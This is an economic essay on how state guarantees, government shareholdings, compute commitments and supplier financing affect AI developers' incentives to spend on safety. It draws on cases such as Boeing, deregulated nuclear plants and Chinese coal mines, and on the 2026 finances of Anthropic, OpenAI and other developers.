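In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its employees had misled the FAA about the software. The Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the government but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its compliance. Most of the $2.5 billion settlement was compensation for airlines, and $243.6 million was a criminal fine.

Two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and in July 2024 the company agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the terms. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute in return for more than $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. The judge dismissed the case that November but said the deal did not secure the accountability needed for the flying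 public.

Boeing's importance probably affected these decisions. Under federal guidelines, prosecutors should consider the harm a conviction would do to employees, shareholders and others who did nothing wrong, and that harm grows with the size of the company. A convicted company can also lose the right to bid for military contracts, unless the Pentagon grants a waiver. Two months before the 2025 agreement, the government had chosen Boeing to build its next fighter jet. But the Justice Department's stated reason was the risk of losing at trial, so outsiders can't tell how much the contracts mattered.

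The FAA was much tougher than the prosecutors. It took back the final inspection of individual 737 MAX planes in 2019, and after the panel blew out it limited how many Boeing could build each month. As with the connected companies in China, scrutiny increased once an accident had made leniency embarrassing. This is discouraging for AI because the first accident might be the worst.

Boeing's finances during the pandemic are better evidence of what investors expected. In March 2020 it asked for at least $60 billion in public support for American aircraft makers, and Congress created a $17 billion loan fund that many people assumed was meant for Boeing. Boeing's chief executive said he would look for money elsewhere if the government insisted on shares. The company then borrowed $25 billion from private investors while its most important plane was still grounded. The Federal Reserve had just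 promised to support the bond market, which helped every large borrower, but lenders may also have assumed that Washington would not let Boeing fail. Boeing could benefit from that assumption without giving the government shares.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

If protection makes companies careless, removing it should make them safer. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the new owners had to sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase their profits.

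Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that were sold with those that stayed with utilities, before and after the sales. The sold reactors became safer, with fewer unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers. In a summary for a general audience, Hausman (2014) calls the estimates noisy because such events are rare. She also cites a study by Davis and Wolfram, who found that the sold plants increased their output by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The extra running time alone might have been expected to lead to more accidents.

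Her explanation is that an unsafe plant loses money when it has to shut down. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor produces electricity for $20 a megawatt-hour and sells it for $50. Each day it is shut down, it loses $720,000 in profit. A utility that could charge its customers for much of that loss had less reason to prevent it.

The improvement may be smaller than Hausman estimated. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of this research. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and it depended heavily on 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in a published comment. There is stronger evidence that safety did not get worse than that it improved.

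The utilities were mostly private companies with protected incomes, and the state had not promised to rescue them. The study therefore tests only part of the argument about guarantees. It suggests that a secure income is not necessary for safety and may weaken the incentive to maintain it. But the new owners earned large operating profits, so the study reveals little about companies short of cash. Hausman warns that the owner of a plant close to permanent closure might skip repairs.

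Hausman's explanation also depends on a regulator that will shut down an unsafe plant, and she doubts that the result would hold without one. An AI developer that the state promised to rescue only from bankruptcy would still bear most of the cost of a temporary shutdown. If the state also replaced the developer's lost revenue, or was too invested in the company to order the shutdown, the incentive she describes would mostly disappear.

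### China's coal mines

China's coal mines seem to contradict the case against state protection. In the mid-2000s, the large state mines, which were the best protected, had roughly one death per million tonnes of coal produced. State mines under local governments had two or three, and small township and village mines, many of them in private hands, had five or six.

Much of the gap came from scale and equipment. The large mines cut coal with machines, while many small ones still used explosives and hand tools. Machines keep people away from the most dangerous work, and a big mine can spread the cost of ventilation and gas monitors over far more coal.

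Machines also make deaths per tonne a misleading measure of the danger to each miner, because they raise the output per miner. Suppose a miner produces 600 tonnes a year in a large mine and 200 in a small one. If the large mine has one death per million tonnes and the small mine has 5.5, their yearly deaths per 10,000 miners are 6 and 11. The small mine's death rate is more than five times as high per tonne but less than twice as high per miner. Unreported deaths in small mines would widen the gap per miner.

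State backing probably still helped. The large mines could borrow from state banks, and Beijing paid for some of their gas control. They could also expect to still be open in ten years. The government repeatedly closed thousands of small mines, so their owners had little reason to buy equipment that would take years to pay for itself. This fits the argument that a secure future encourages safety investment, although nobody has separated that effect from the effects of a mine's size and funding.

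The averages also hide some very large accidents. In February 2005 a gas explosion killed 214 people at Sunjiawan, a large state mine in the north-east. A big mine can have few deaths per tonne and still put hundreds of people at risk at once.

State ownership did not guarantee good enforcement. Fisman and Wang note that China's Ministry of Coal Industry had been responsible for both raising output and keeping miners safe. Since 2001, a separate safety agency has overseen enforcement. Jia and Nie studied large state mines from 1995 to 2005 and found higher death rates when provinces controlled the mines than when the central government did. They argue that provincial control made it easier for local officials and mine managers to collude. Who inspects a mine for the state therefore seems to matter as much as who owns it.

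Other countries have separated the two roles after similar problems. The United States split its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Until after the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted the industry.

### A government with shares in AI developers

OpenAI has discussed giving the federal government a 5% stake, which would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). Critics see a conflict of interest. *The Doomsday Moat*, an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, argues that if the government held the stake, any restriction that cut OpenAI's revenue would reduce the value of a public asset. Mukunda, in *Sam Altman offers a Trojan Horse to American taxpayers*, adds that the government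 would be regulator, gatekeeper and shareholder at once, and that voters could check its performance as a shareholder every day on their phones.

The money at stake may be too small to change many decisions. Suppose delaying a model's release would reduce OpenAI's value by 2%, or $17 billion. The public would lose $850 million on a 5% stake. If the delay made a $500 billion accident one percentage point less likely, it would prevent $5 billion in expected harm. A government that counted only the public's gains and losses would still order the delay. With the 50% stake that Sanders proposed, the public would lose $8.5 billion, and the same government would allow the release.

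The 21% federal tax on corporate profits already gives Washington a larger claim on the company's future profits than a 5% stake would. Few people argue that this tax makes regulators afraid to regulate. A stake differs mainly because its value is visible. A fall in the share price makes the news, but nobody sees the tax revenue lost when a model is delayed. Mukunda recalls that a failed federal loan guarantee to the solar company Solyndra became a major line of attack in the 2012 election, while the same office's successful support for Tesla won little credit. A politician who remembers this may give a $0.85 billion loss much more weight than its size warrants.

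The conflict would change if other leading developers also contributed shares, as Altman has suggested. A fund with shares in every developer would lose less from a restriction on one of them, because some customers would move to the others. But it would lose more from a rule that slowed the whole industry, and several of the race models in the previous section suggest that only such a rule would make much difference.

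#### Could a shareholder demand more safety?

Defenders of public ownership can reply that a government also has power as a shareholder. It could use its votes to ask for longer tests, or insist on a special share with a veto over releases. *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, a Hindustan Times editorial that opposes the plan, gives examples of governments using such power. France used its stake in the carmaker Renault to prevent plant closures, and the Trump administration used its veto at U.S. Steel to keep an Illinois plant open. These cases show that shareholding governments can overrule managers, but both governments did so to save jobs.

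A 5% stake would give the government little control by itself. In the Intel deal, the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. OpenAI's shares would go into a fund modelled on Alaska's oil fund, which exists to earn returns, so the new fund's managers would have little reason to ask for a costly delay.

A state that invests in companies can relax its standards when applying them threatens to become expensive, as Norway did in November 2025. The country's oil fund has long refused to invest in companies that break its ethical rules. Parliament suspended new exclusions while it reviewed those rules, partly because the government feared that the fund might have to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies. The suspension was temporary, and the rules concerned matters such as human rights and war, not product safety.

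The best argument for using government shareholdings to demand safeguards is that American regulators have few legal powers over AI releases. A contract could give the government a right to test models and delay their release that the law does not provide. But the government could ask for the same right in return for loans or computing power, without owning shares whose price might fall.

#### The GPT-5.6 delay

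The government has already held back AI models without owning shares in the companies that made them. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI postponed the full release of GPT-5.6 and gave access only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, says the company did so at the government's request and planned a wider release within weeks. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of approved organisations at around 20, and The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government approved them one by one.

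The request followed an executive order earlier that month that set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, in The Straits Times, reports that Altman accepted extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". His objection was reasonable, because officials can use that power to reward their friends as well as to protect the public.

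TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that on 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, and that the company disabled the models for everyone. Ziady dates the end of the restrictions to 30 June. OpenAI, which was discussing a public stake, received a request rather than an order. Anthropic had held no such talks, according to Notes from the Circus.

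Two cases are too few to show that this was favouritism, though it looks like it. The models were different, and Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the government. The government also restricted OpenAI's launch, even though the two had discussed a government stake in the company for more than a year.

News of the 5% proposal came less than a week after the delay, and Notes from the Circus calls the offer "political insurance". The long history of the talks suggests that the delay did not prompt them, although the delay may have made them more urgent. As long as the government owns no shares in OpenAI, the June request shows what it will do when a delay costs it no money directly. If it later becomes a shareholder, researchers could compare how often it asks for delays, how long they last and whether OpenAI's rivals are treated the same way.

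## How AI developers differ in capital needs and in the ways they can fail

In the worked example, the company had a 40% chance of business failure. For Google's AI work the chance is probably close to zero, because advertising pays for it. A start-up that rents its chips may have to find new investors every year, so a survival guarantee is worth far more to it. Whether the guarantee makes either developer safer depends on how that developer expects to fail.

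### How a developer could fail

A developer can run out of money because investors lose interest. In early October 2026, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth as much as $2 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They lowered their estimates to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances. A fall in technology shares on 5 November lowered the range to $1.2–1.3 trillion, which safety work at Anthropic could not have prevented. Safety spending matters to this kind of failure mainly because an accident at one developer could scare investors away from all of them. A state rescue is plausible because a panic hurts many companies at once and politicians can blame the market instead of the managers.

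A developer can also fail because its revenue doesn't cover the computing capacity it has ordered, even if it has many customers. Data centres take years to build, so developers sign contracts long before they know how much demand there will be, and they still have to pay if revenue is lower than expected. More safety spending makes this failure slightly more likely, because a model earns nothing while the company holds it back for testing, but the chips cost the same. A government might help if banks had lent heavily against the contracts, but it would be rescuing the company from the results of its own decision to sign them.

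A rival with a better product can take customers away within months. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and partly to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47% that quarter, so this was a very mild case. Safety testing can increase the risk of losing customers by delaying a release, though a reputation for reliability may also attract them. A government has little reason to save a developer that loses to another domestic company. It has much more if the winner is foreign, since Bessent's remark that American developers are a shield against foreign AI would then apply directly.

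Safety spending most clearly affects failures that begin with an accident. A serious incident could ruin a developer through lawsuits, lost customers or a regulator's order to stop selling. A rescue would depend, as TEPCO's did, on whether the state needed the company's services badly enough to defy public anger. The state would be unlikely to rescue a developer that mostly sells a chatbot to the public.

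A catastrophe would cause more harm than the developer could pay for. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover such an incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Safety spending can make a catastrophe less likely, but the owners lose no more in a catastrophe than in a smaller accident that closes the company. A government that could still act would probably spend its money on the victims, not the shareholders.

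These failures can also cause one another. Suppose a developer earns $30 billion a year, owes $25 billion a year for computing and has $5 billion in cash. After an accident, a regulator stops it from selling its AI models for three months. It has no revenue in that time but still owes $6.25 billion, so it runs out of money before the halt ends. A developer without fixed contracts could have waited out the halt. In the model, accidents and business failures were independent, but at a developer with heavy commitments even a small accident can cause a business failure.

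This gives the owners more reason to avoid accidents, as with Hausman's reactors, which lost money every day they were shut down. It may also make the regulator hesitate to order a three-month halt in sales, because the order could close the company for good. A business rescue would then help enforcement, because the regulator could halt sales without destroying the developer.

### Anthropic's accounts

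Anthropic has published much fuller accounts than any other large independent developer because it had to do so before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that it was earning at a rate of $81 billion a year by the end of October.

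About $94 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the nine months came from notes and similar instruments that investors could exchange for shares. These became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss even though the company paid out no cash. The business itself roughly broke even. It made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter and lost $0.5 billion, about 3% of its revenue, in the third.

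#### What the totals count

News reports put Anthropic's compute commitments at anywhere from about $400 billion to $900 billion, mostly because they used filings from different dates and added up different items. Reuters worked from a confidential draft in September (carried in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*). *Fortune* used the prospectus, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) added up contracts described in the public filing.

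| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417bn | UA.News | Contracts already signed with computing suppliers, for terms of one to 20 years |
| $518bn | CNA | Expected spending with six partners over a decade, from the September draft |
| $542–567bn | UA.News | The $417bn, plus $125–150bn of capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 |
| $637bn | Kahawatungu | Seven named contracts in the public filing of 26 October |
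| $782–807bn | Tom's Hardware | Those seven contracts, a supply deal with the chip maker AMD and the reserved capacity |
| $900.9bn | Observer | All purchase commitments and leases in the amended filing of 10 November |

The last figure is the best total because it comes from Anthropic, not from a reporter adding up other figures. The October filing had left the total blank. *Fortune* also took a total of $895.4 billion from an amended filing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). It described this as spending on data centres, so the small difference between the two totals may be commitments for other things.

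The $518 billion consists of $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for xAI (now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX), $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for AMD. Anthropic said that for about 80% of this, it either could not cancel or would have to pay even if it did not use the capacity. The contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to almost exactly that share. By the time of the public filing, the xAI contract had grown to $120.5 billion, and Anthropic had new contracts worth about $86 billion with Nscale and Lambda, two companies that rent out Nvidia chips.

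These totals do not measure how close Anthropic is to failure. Only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and some of the rest runs until 2045. The xAI contract is also much less binding than its size suggests, because either side can cancel at 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic could leave after paying perhaps $22 billion from December onwards, less than a fifth of the headline amount, but xAI, which is one of its competitors, could also leave.

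#### How long the money would last

At the end of June, Anthropic held more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit. In November, it sold 956 million new shares at $83 each and another $26 billion of shares privately, mostly to its suppliers (WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026)). The sales raised about $105 billion before fees, giving it roughly $250 billion to draw on.

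Suppose Anthropic's revenue never rises above $81 billion a year. If a fifth of it goes to sales partners and marketing, about the same share as in the first half of 2026, and $15 billion goes to staff and other costs, Anthropic has about $50 billion left for computing. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, and the Nscale and Lambda contracts would add about $12 billion. Anthropic would then lose $65 billion a year and use up its $250 billion in just under four years.

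Cancelling the xAI contract would save about $37 billion a year and make the money last almost nine years, or about four if revenue also halved. These rough estimates leave out interest and the capacity reserved for later years. Still, Anthropic is far from the position of the developer that had six weeks of cash and a reason to skip its tests. If Anthropic fails for business reasons, its managers will probably see it coming long before it happens.

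A default could make that failure happen sooner. CNA's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that if Anthropic misses certain payments or breaks certain terms, a large part of its lease obligations could fall due at once. The default could also stop it from using Broadcom's loan to pay them. Banks might withdraw their credit lines, which are part of the $146.6 billion. A company that could pay its ordinary bills for three years could therefore fail within weeks of breaking one of those terms.

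### The other developers

| Developer | Cash or new money | Revenue | Debt | Computing commitments or spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $146.6bn with unused credit (30 September 2026), then about $105bn from share sales (November 2026) | $81bn a year (31 October 2026) | May borrow up to $42bn from Broadcom (March 2026 agreement) | $900.9bn to 2045 (November 2026) |
| OpenAI | Not published | About $50bn a year (October 2026) | Not published | $1.4tn (late 2025), then about $600bn by 2030 (February 2026) |
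| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | $127bn (end of 2025) | $403bn (2025) | $47bn long-term (end of 2025) | $91bn of capital spending (2025) |
| Meta | $82bn (end of 2025) | $201bn (2025) | $59bn long-term (end of 2025) | $72bn of capital spending (2025) |
| xAI (SpaceX) | SpaceX raised $85.7bn (June 2026) | About $37bn a year from Anthropic if the contract continues (from December 2026) | xAI borrowed $5bn (July 2025) | No separate total |
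| Mistral | Raised €1.7bn (September 2025) | Over $400m a year (early 2026) | Borrowed $830m for a data centre (March 2026) | No comparable total |
| Zhipu | Raised about $560m in its listing (January 2026) | About 720m yuan, or $100m (2025) | Mostly funded by selling shares | No comparable total |
| MiniMax | Raised about $620m in its listing (January 2026) | $79m (2025) | Mostly funded by selling shares | No comparable total |
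| DeepSeek | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

The rows for Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX give figures for the parent company, which can spend this money on AI but doesn't have to. The figures for OpenAI are the least certain. Its revenue figure comes from The Paypers, which says an unnamed source told Reuters what the company had said to investors. OpenAI declined to comment. The $1.4 trillion figure appears in Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025), but OpenAI later gave investors the much lower target in the table.

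Anthropic's commitments equal about 11 years of revenue at its October rate, while OpenAI's equal about 12 years on the lower figure and 28 on the higher. The comparison is crude because OpenAI's partners may pay for some of its data centres and its target includes spending that no contract requires. In 2025, OpenAI forecast an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028, about three-quarters of its expected revenue that year. Outsiders cannot tell how close OpenAI is to failure without knowing how much cash it has.

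A few hundred million dollars is a large sum for Mistral, Zhipu or MiniMax, whereas Anthropic pays xAI more than $3 billion a month for chips. Small developers cannot fail the way large ones can because nobody would sign a $100 billion contract with them. If they fail, it is more likely to be because they missed a funding round or because a larger competitor gave away a better model. DeepSeek is unusual because it grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund whose profits paid for its early work, so for a time it resembled a small version of Google's AI unit.

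### Which developers gain most from a guarantee

In the worked example, the company had a 40% chance of business failure, and guaranteeing its rescue from such a failure added $510 million to its safety spending. If that chance were 5%, the guarantee would add only about $50 million. A developer with heavy fixed commitments and modest cash is more likely to fail, so the guarantee would increase its safety spending the most.

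Anthropic fits this description less well than its $900.9 billion of commitments suggests. It has enough money to survive several bad years, so a promise to rescue it would probably add little to its safety spending. The promise might add more to OpenAI's, depending on how much cash OpenAI has. If growth stalls, the promise could greatly increase safety spending at both companies by around 2029, when their contracts will cost far more each year than they do now. But it might also encourage them to sign more contracts, which would cancel out the benefit.

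Fixed commitments to pay for chips can make some safety work cheaper when demand falls. At least 66% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware. The company said that customers wanted more computing than it could supply, so safety tests used chip time that it could otherwise have sold. If demand fell, Anthropic would still have to pay for most of the chips, and running safety tests on idle ones would add almost nothing to its costs. A developer in a slump may therefore have plenty of computing power for safety work but not want to delay a product that might revive its sales.

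#### Units of rich parents

Google and Meta already give their AI units something close to a survival guarantee. Meta has absorbed more than $70 billion of losses since 2020 at Reality Labs, its virtual-reality unit, and could cover losses in AI the same way. This is Kornai's soft budget constraint inside a private-sector company. A state promise to rescue the parent from business failure would add almost nothing to the protection these AI units already have.

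The parent also has more to lose in an accident. Victims who won a case against Google could collect from its advertising profits, unless the courts confined their claims to a subsidiary with few assets. An accident that cut the value of a $4 trillion company by 5% would cost its owners $200 billion, twice what the owners in the worked example had at stake. A promise of accident rescue could seriously weaken the parent's incentive to prevent accidents, but only those large enough to threaten the whole parent.

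However, the people who run an AI unit can lose their jobs while the parent company prospers. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI organisation in October 2025, when it had tens of billions of dollars in cash. A manager who expects the parent to merge or close a unit that falls behind is under much the same pressure as the founder of a start-up. A state guarantee for the parent would not relieve that pressure.

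Even parent companies have limited funds. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, accounted for 10% of the world's new investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024 (The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*). Their free cash flow, the money left after investment, was shrinking fast, according to Realtid's *IMF*. A parent that has to borrow may scrutinize a loss-making unit more closely.

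xAI may have the strongest implicit guarantee of any American developer, for reasons that have little to do with AI. The US government depends on SpaceX to launch military satellites and carry astronauts, and would find it very hard to let the company close. Lenders to SpaceX can count on that. But the government could save the rockets and sell or shut the AI business, so xAI's own managers have less protection than the parent's lenders.

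#### Political favour

Small developers with state backing may lose official support before they lose their customers. South Korea's reviews are the clearest example. If the ministry ranks the teams by model capability, a team that spends two months on safety tests is more likely to be eliminated. If officials mainly fear embarrassment, the team has a reason to prevent anything that might make the news, but less reason to worry about a danger nobody would notice for years. A guarantee would free the team from the next review, so its effect on safety would depend on what the reviewers had rewarded.

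State backing affects small developers differently. MiniMax earns most of its revenue outside China, so foreign customers could stop buying from it over an unsafe product even if Chinese officials protected it. Zhipu earned most of its revenue in the first half of 2025 by installing models on the premises of organisations in China, which probably makes it more dependent on goodwill at home. Mistral has the French army as a customer but also sells to private companies, so its survival does not depend only on politics.

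Large American developers also depend on political favour. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let it be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated illegally, but in September an appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, as Nolan reports.

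Anthropic's owners have little reason to expect the same treatment in a crisis as the owners of a company the president likes. If the government promised to protect the AI industry in general, OpenAI's owners might believe it and Anthropic's might not, so the same promise could have opposite effects on the two companies' safety spending. Political favour can also disappear at an election. The winners of the November midterms would have to approve the money for a large rescue, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes them as sceptical of data centres.

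### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier of chips or cloud computing invests in a developer, lends it money or guarantees its debts, and the developer promises in return to buy the supplier's products. The supplier's money then comes back to it as sales.

The IMF examined 14 such deals made since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue, according to a blog post that accompanied the IMF's October 2026 report and is quoted in Milliyet's *IMF, finansal istikrara yönelik yapay zeka, tahvil faizleri ve siber saldırı risklerine* (2026). Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* (2026) adds that about $320 billion of the debt was linked to the companies that received the investments. Some of this debt did not appear on those companies' balance sheets as ordinary borrowing.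 The equity, debt and revenue figures measure different things, so they should not be added together.

If the developer gets into trouble, the supplier loses its investment and its customer at the same time. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk", according to EnterpriseAM's *IMF flags AI leverage, bond yields, and cyber attacks as threats* (2026). The IMF has become more worried. In October 2025, according to Realtid, its then chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that companies were paying for the AI boom mainly with equity, so a fall in share prices would not necessarily spread to the financial system. In April 2026 the IMF noted that circular financing was growing but judged its effect on financial stability to be modest. By October it was calling for capital charges on AI-related exposures and limits on excessive borrowing.

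#### How suppliers affect a rescue

Suppliers may try to rescue a developer before any government does. Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, stakes worth about $306 billion together at the November offer price (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026)). Both also sell computing power to Anthropic, so they have two reasons to keep it in business. But they also compete with it, and might prefer to buy it cheaply. Their shares carry no votes under the structure described in Anthropic's prospectus, so they would have to bargain for control in return for new money.

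Broadcom would find it harder to refuse to help Anthropic. It designs chips for Anthropic, has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion, and has guaranteed part of the debt on the equipment that Anthropic will lease. It also expects Anthropic to be its largest computing customer in 2027. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose sales and loan repayments and have to pay out on the guarantee, just when Anthropic needed its help.

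Circular deals therefore make a state rescue more likely if the whole industry is in trouble, because the failure of one developer would weaken several large companies and the banks that lend to them. They may make a rescue less likely if only one developer is in trouble, because its suppliers can afford to support it. The argument that OpenAI or Anthropic is too connected to fail is strongest in a general panic, when a developer's trouble has the least to do with its safety spending.

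#### Pressure from the loan terms

Delay could also make Broadcom's loan more expensive for Anthropic. According to UA.News, Anthropic would normally pay 9% interest on the notes, but 13% if it did not meet certain revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, the difference is $1.68 billion a year, almost as much as the whole safety budget of the company in the worked example. If Anthropic missed the conditions, Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. It would receive shares worth about $49 billion for notes worth $42 billion, at the other shareholders' expense.

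If holding back a model for two months made Anthropic miss the revenue conditions, the delay would cost far more than the lost sales, and a manager who wanted to wait would have a harder time persuading the board. This situation resembles that of the factories where injuries rose after the company had breached a loan condition. Anthropic did not expect to sell any of these notes before its share offering and may not need them now that it has raised so much money. A developer with fewer choices could easily have to accept similar terms.

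A state guarantee of the company's survival would not cancel such a clause. To reduce the pressure on safety, a government would have to offer cheaper financing to replace the loan or persuade the supplier to change the terms.

### Saving the company or saving its assets

A government can save what it values in an AI developer and still let the company fail. The satellite phone company Iridium spent about $5 billion on its network and went bankrupt in 1999, nine months after starting service. In 2000 new owners bought the system for about $25 million, helped by a two-year, $72 million contract from the US Defense Department. The original shareholders lost almost everything, but the department kept its satellite phone service.

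A government might similarly want to save an AI developer's data centres, the lenders who paid for them, and its models.

Data centres need the least help. Anthropic rents most of its computing capacity, so if it closed, Amazon, Google and its other suppliers would still own the chips and could look for new customers. But Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA told *Fortune*, according to UA.News, that Google's chips, which Broadcom supplies, are riskier to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. A government could support the market by renting some of the capacity for its own research or for universities, and the failed developer's owners would receive nothing.

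Lenders are more likely to receive public money, because banks, insurers and pension funds hold the debt. Broadcom's guarantee shows how lenders can be helped without giving money to the developer. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company, in a $63 billion deal, that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the chips sold, and Broadcom will cover any shortfall between the sale price and 72.5% of the debt. If $60 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion, the lenders would lose $16.5 billion, and Anthropic's shareholders would get none of the money. A state could offer a similar guarantee for the remaining 27.5% of the debt.

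Promises to lenders would change neither chance of rescue in the model, so owners would have as much reason as before to avoid an accident, but their future would be no more secure. The owners of a developer close to failure would still be tempted to gamble on an untested AI model, and cheaper loans could bring the company to that point sooner.

#### Keeping the models running

Models are the easiest of an AI developer's assets to preserve, because a model is a very large file of numbers that costs almost nothing to copy, but they are also the hardest to preserve safely. DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax have published many of their models, so anyone with enough chips could keep using them if the companies closed. A government therefore doesn't need to rescue these developers to keep their existing models available, but it also couldn't withdraw the models if they turned out to be dangerous.

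OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models private. If one of them failed, a court would normally seek the highest bidder, although a government could object to a foreign buyer or take over the models itself. Nolan lists nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. Shareholders might get very little in a government takeover, so the prospect of one after an accident would not make them careless.

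The managers might see things differently. A government that took over a frontier model would need people who understood it, and would probably ask many of the staff to stay. For a founder who expected to be one of them, a rescue of the models would be rather like a rescue of the company, even if her shares became worthless.

The rescue could itself create a danger if the staff left. Private models depend on people who watch for misuse, repair weaknesses and guard the model file against theft. Those people could find other jobs within days of a bankruptcy, and a creditor who wanted quick repayment would have little reason to keep paying them. If a government saved the models and chips but let the safety team leave, it would own a powerful system without the staff who knew how to control it.

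## What the conduct of AI developers shows so far

Anthropic's 335-page prospectus devotes 93 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warns that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to test and safeguard them. But it does not break down its computing costs by type of work, so investors cannot tell how much it spends on safety. No other developer is known to publish a better figure for safety spending.

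### What developers disclose

The most useful figure so far is Anthropic's own estimate, cited in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), that about 6% of its research computing went to safety. The estimate covers a single week and relies on best-effort labels. Gan also calculates from the company's prospectus that at least 73% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. If research accounted for 73% and the week was typical, safety took about 4.4% of all computing, or roughly $240 million of the $5.56 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter. The true figure could be much lower, because the 73% also includes free users and the company's everyday use of its own models.

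Companies' safety percentages can be compared only if they are shares of the same total and use the same definition of safety. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had already secured to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. If its computing power has since grown tenfold, 20% of the old amount is 2% of the new one. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work. That same year, a group of prominent researchers asked developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use. A developer could meet that target with work on bias or privacy, which would not count toward OpenAI's pledge.

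Developers also have to decide what counts as safety. Researchers worked on training AI models with human feedback partly to make them follow people's wishes, and the same method helped make ChatGPT a successful product. A company can count all of that work as safety if it wants to look responsible, or none of it if it uses a stricter definition.

Annual totals also don't show when the work happens. Gan starts from the same assumed 75% chance of catastrophe as the race model described earlier. Diverting extra computing from customers to safety work at a constant rate lowers the chance to 57.7%. Doing more of that work early, with the same loss to customers, lowers it to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger.

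Other measures of safety investment are even weaker. No leading developer is known to publish a regular count of its safety staff, and a company can raise such a count by giving its security engineers a new job title. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke classified publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by their titles and found a falling share of safety work at Anthropic. But Finke counted a short blog post the same as a year-long project, and warns that publications mean different things at the three companies.

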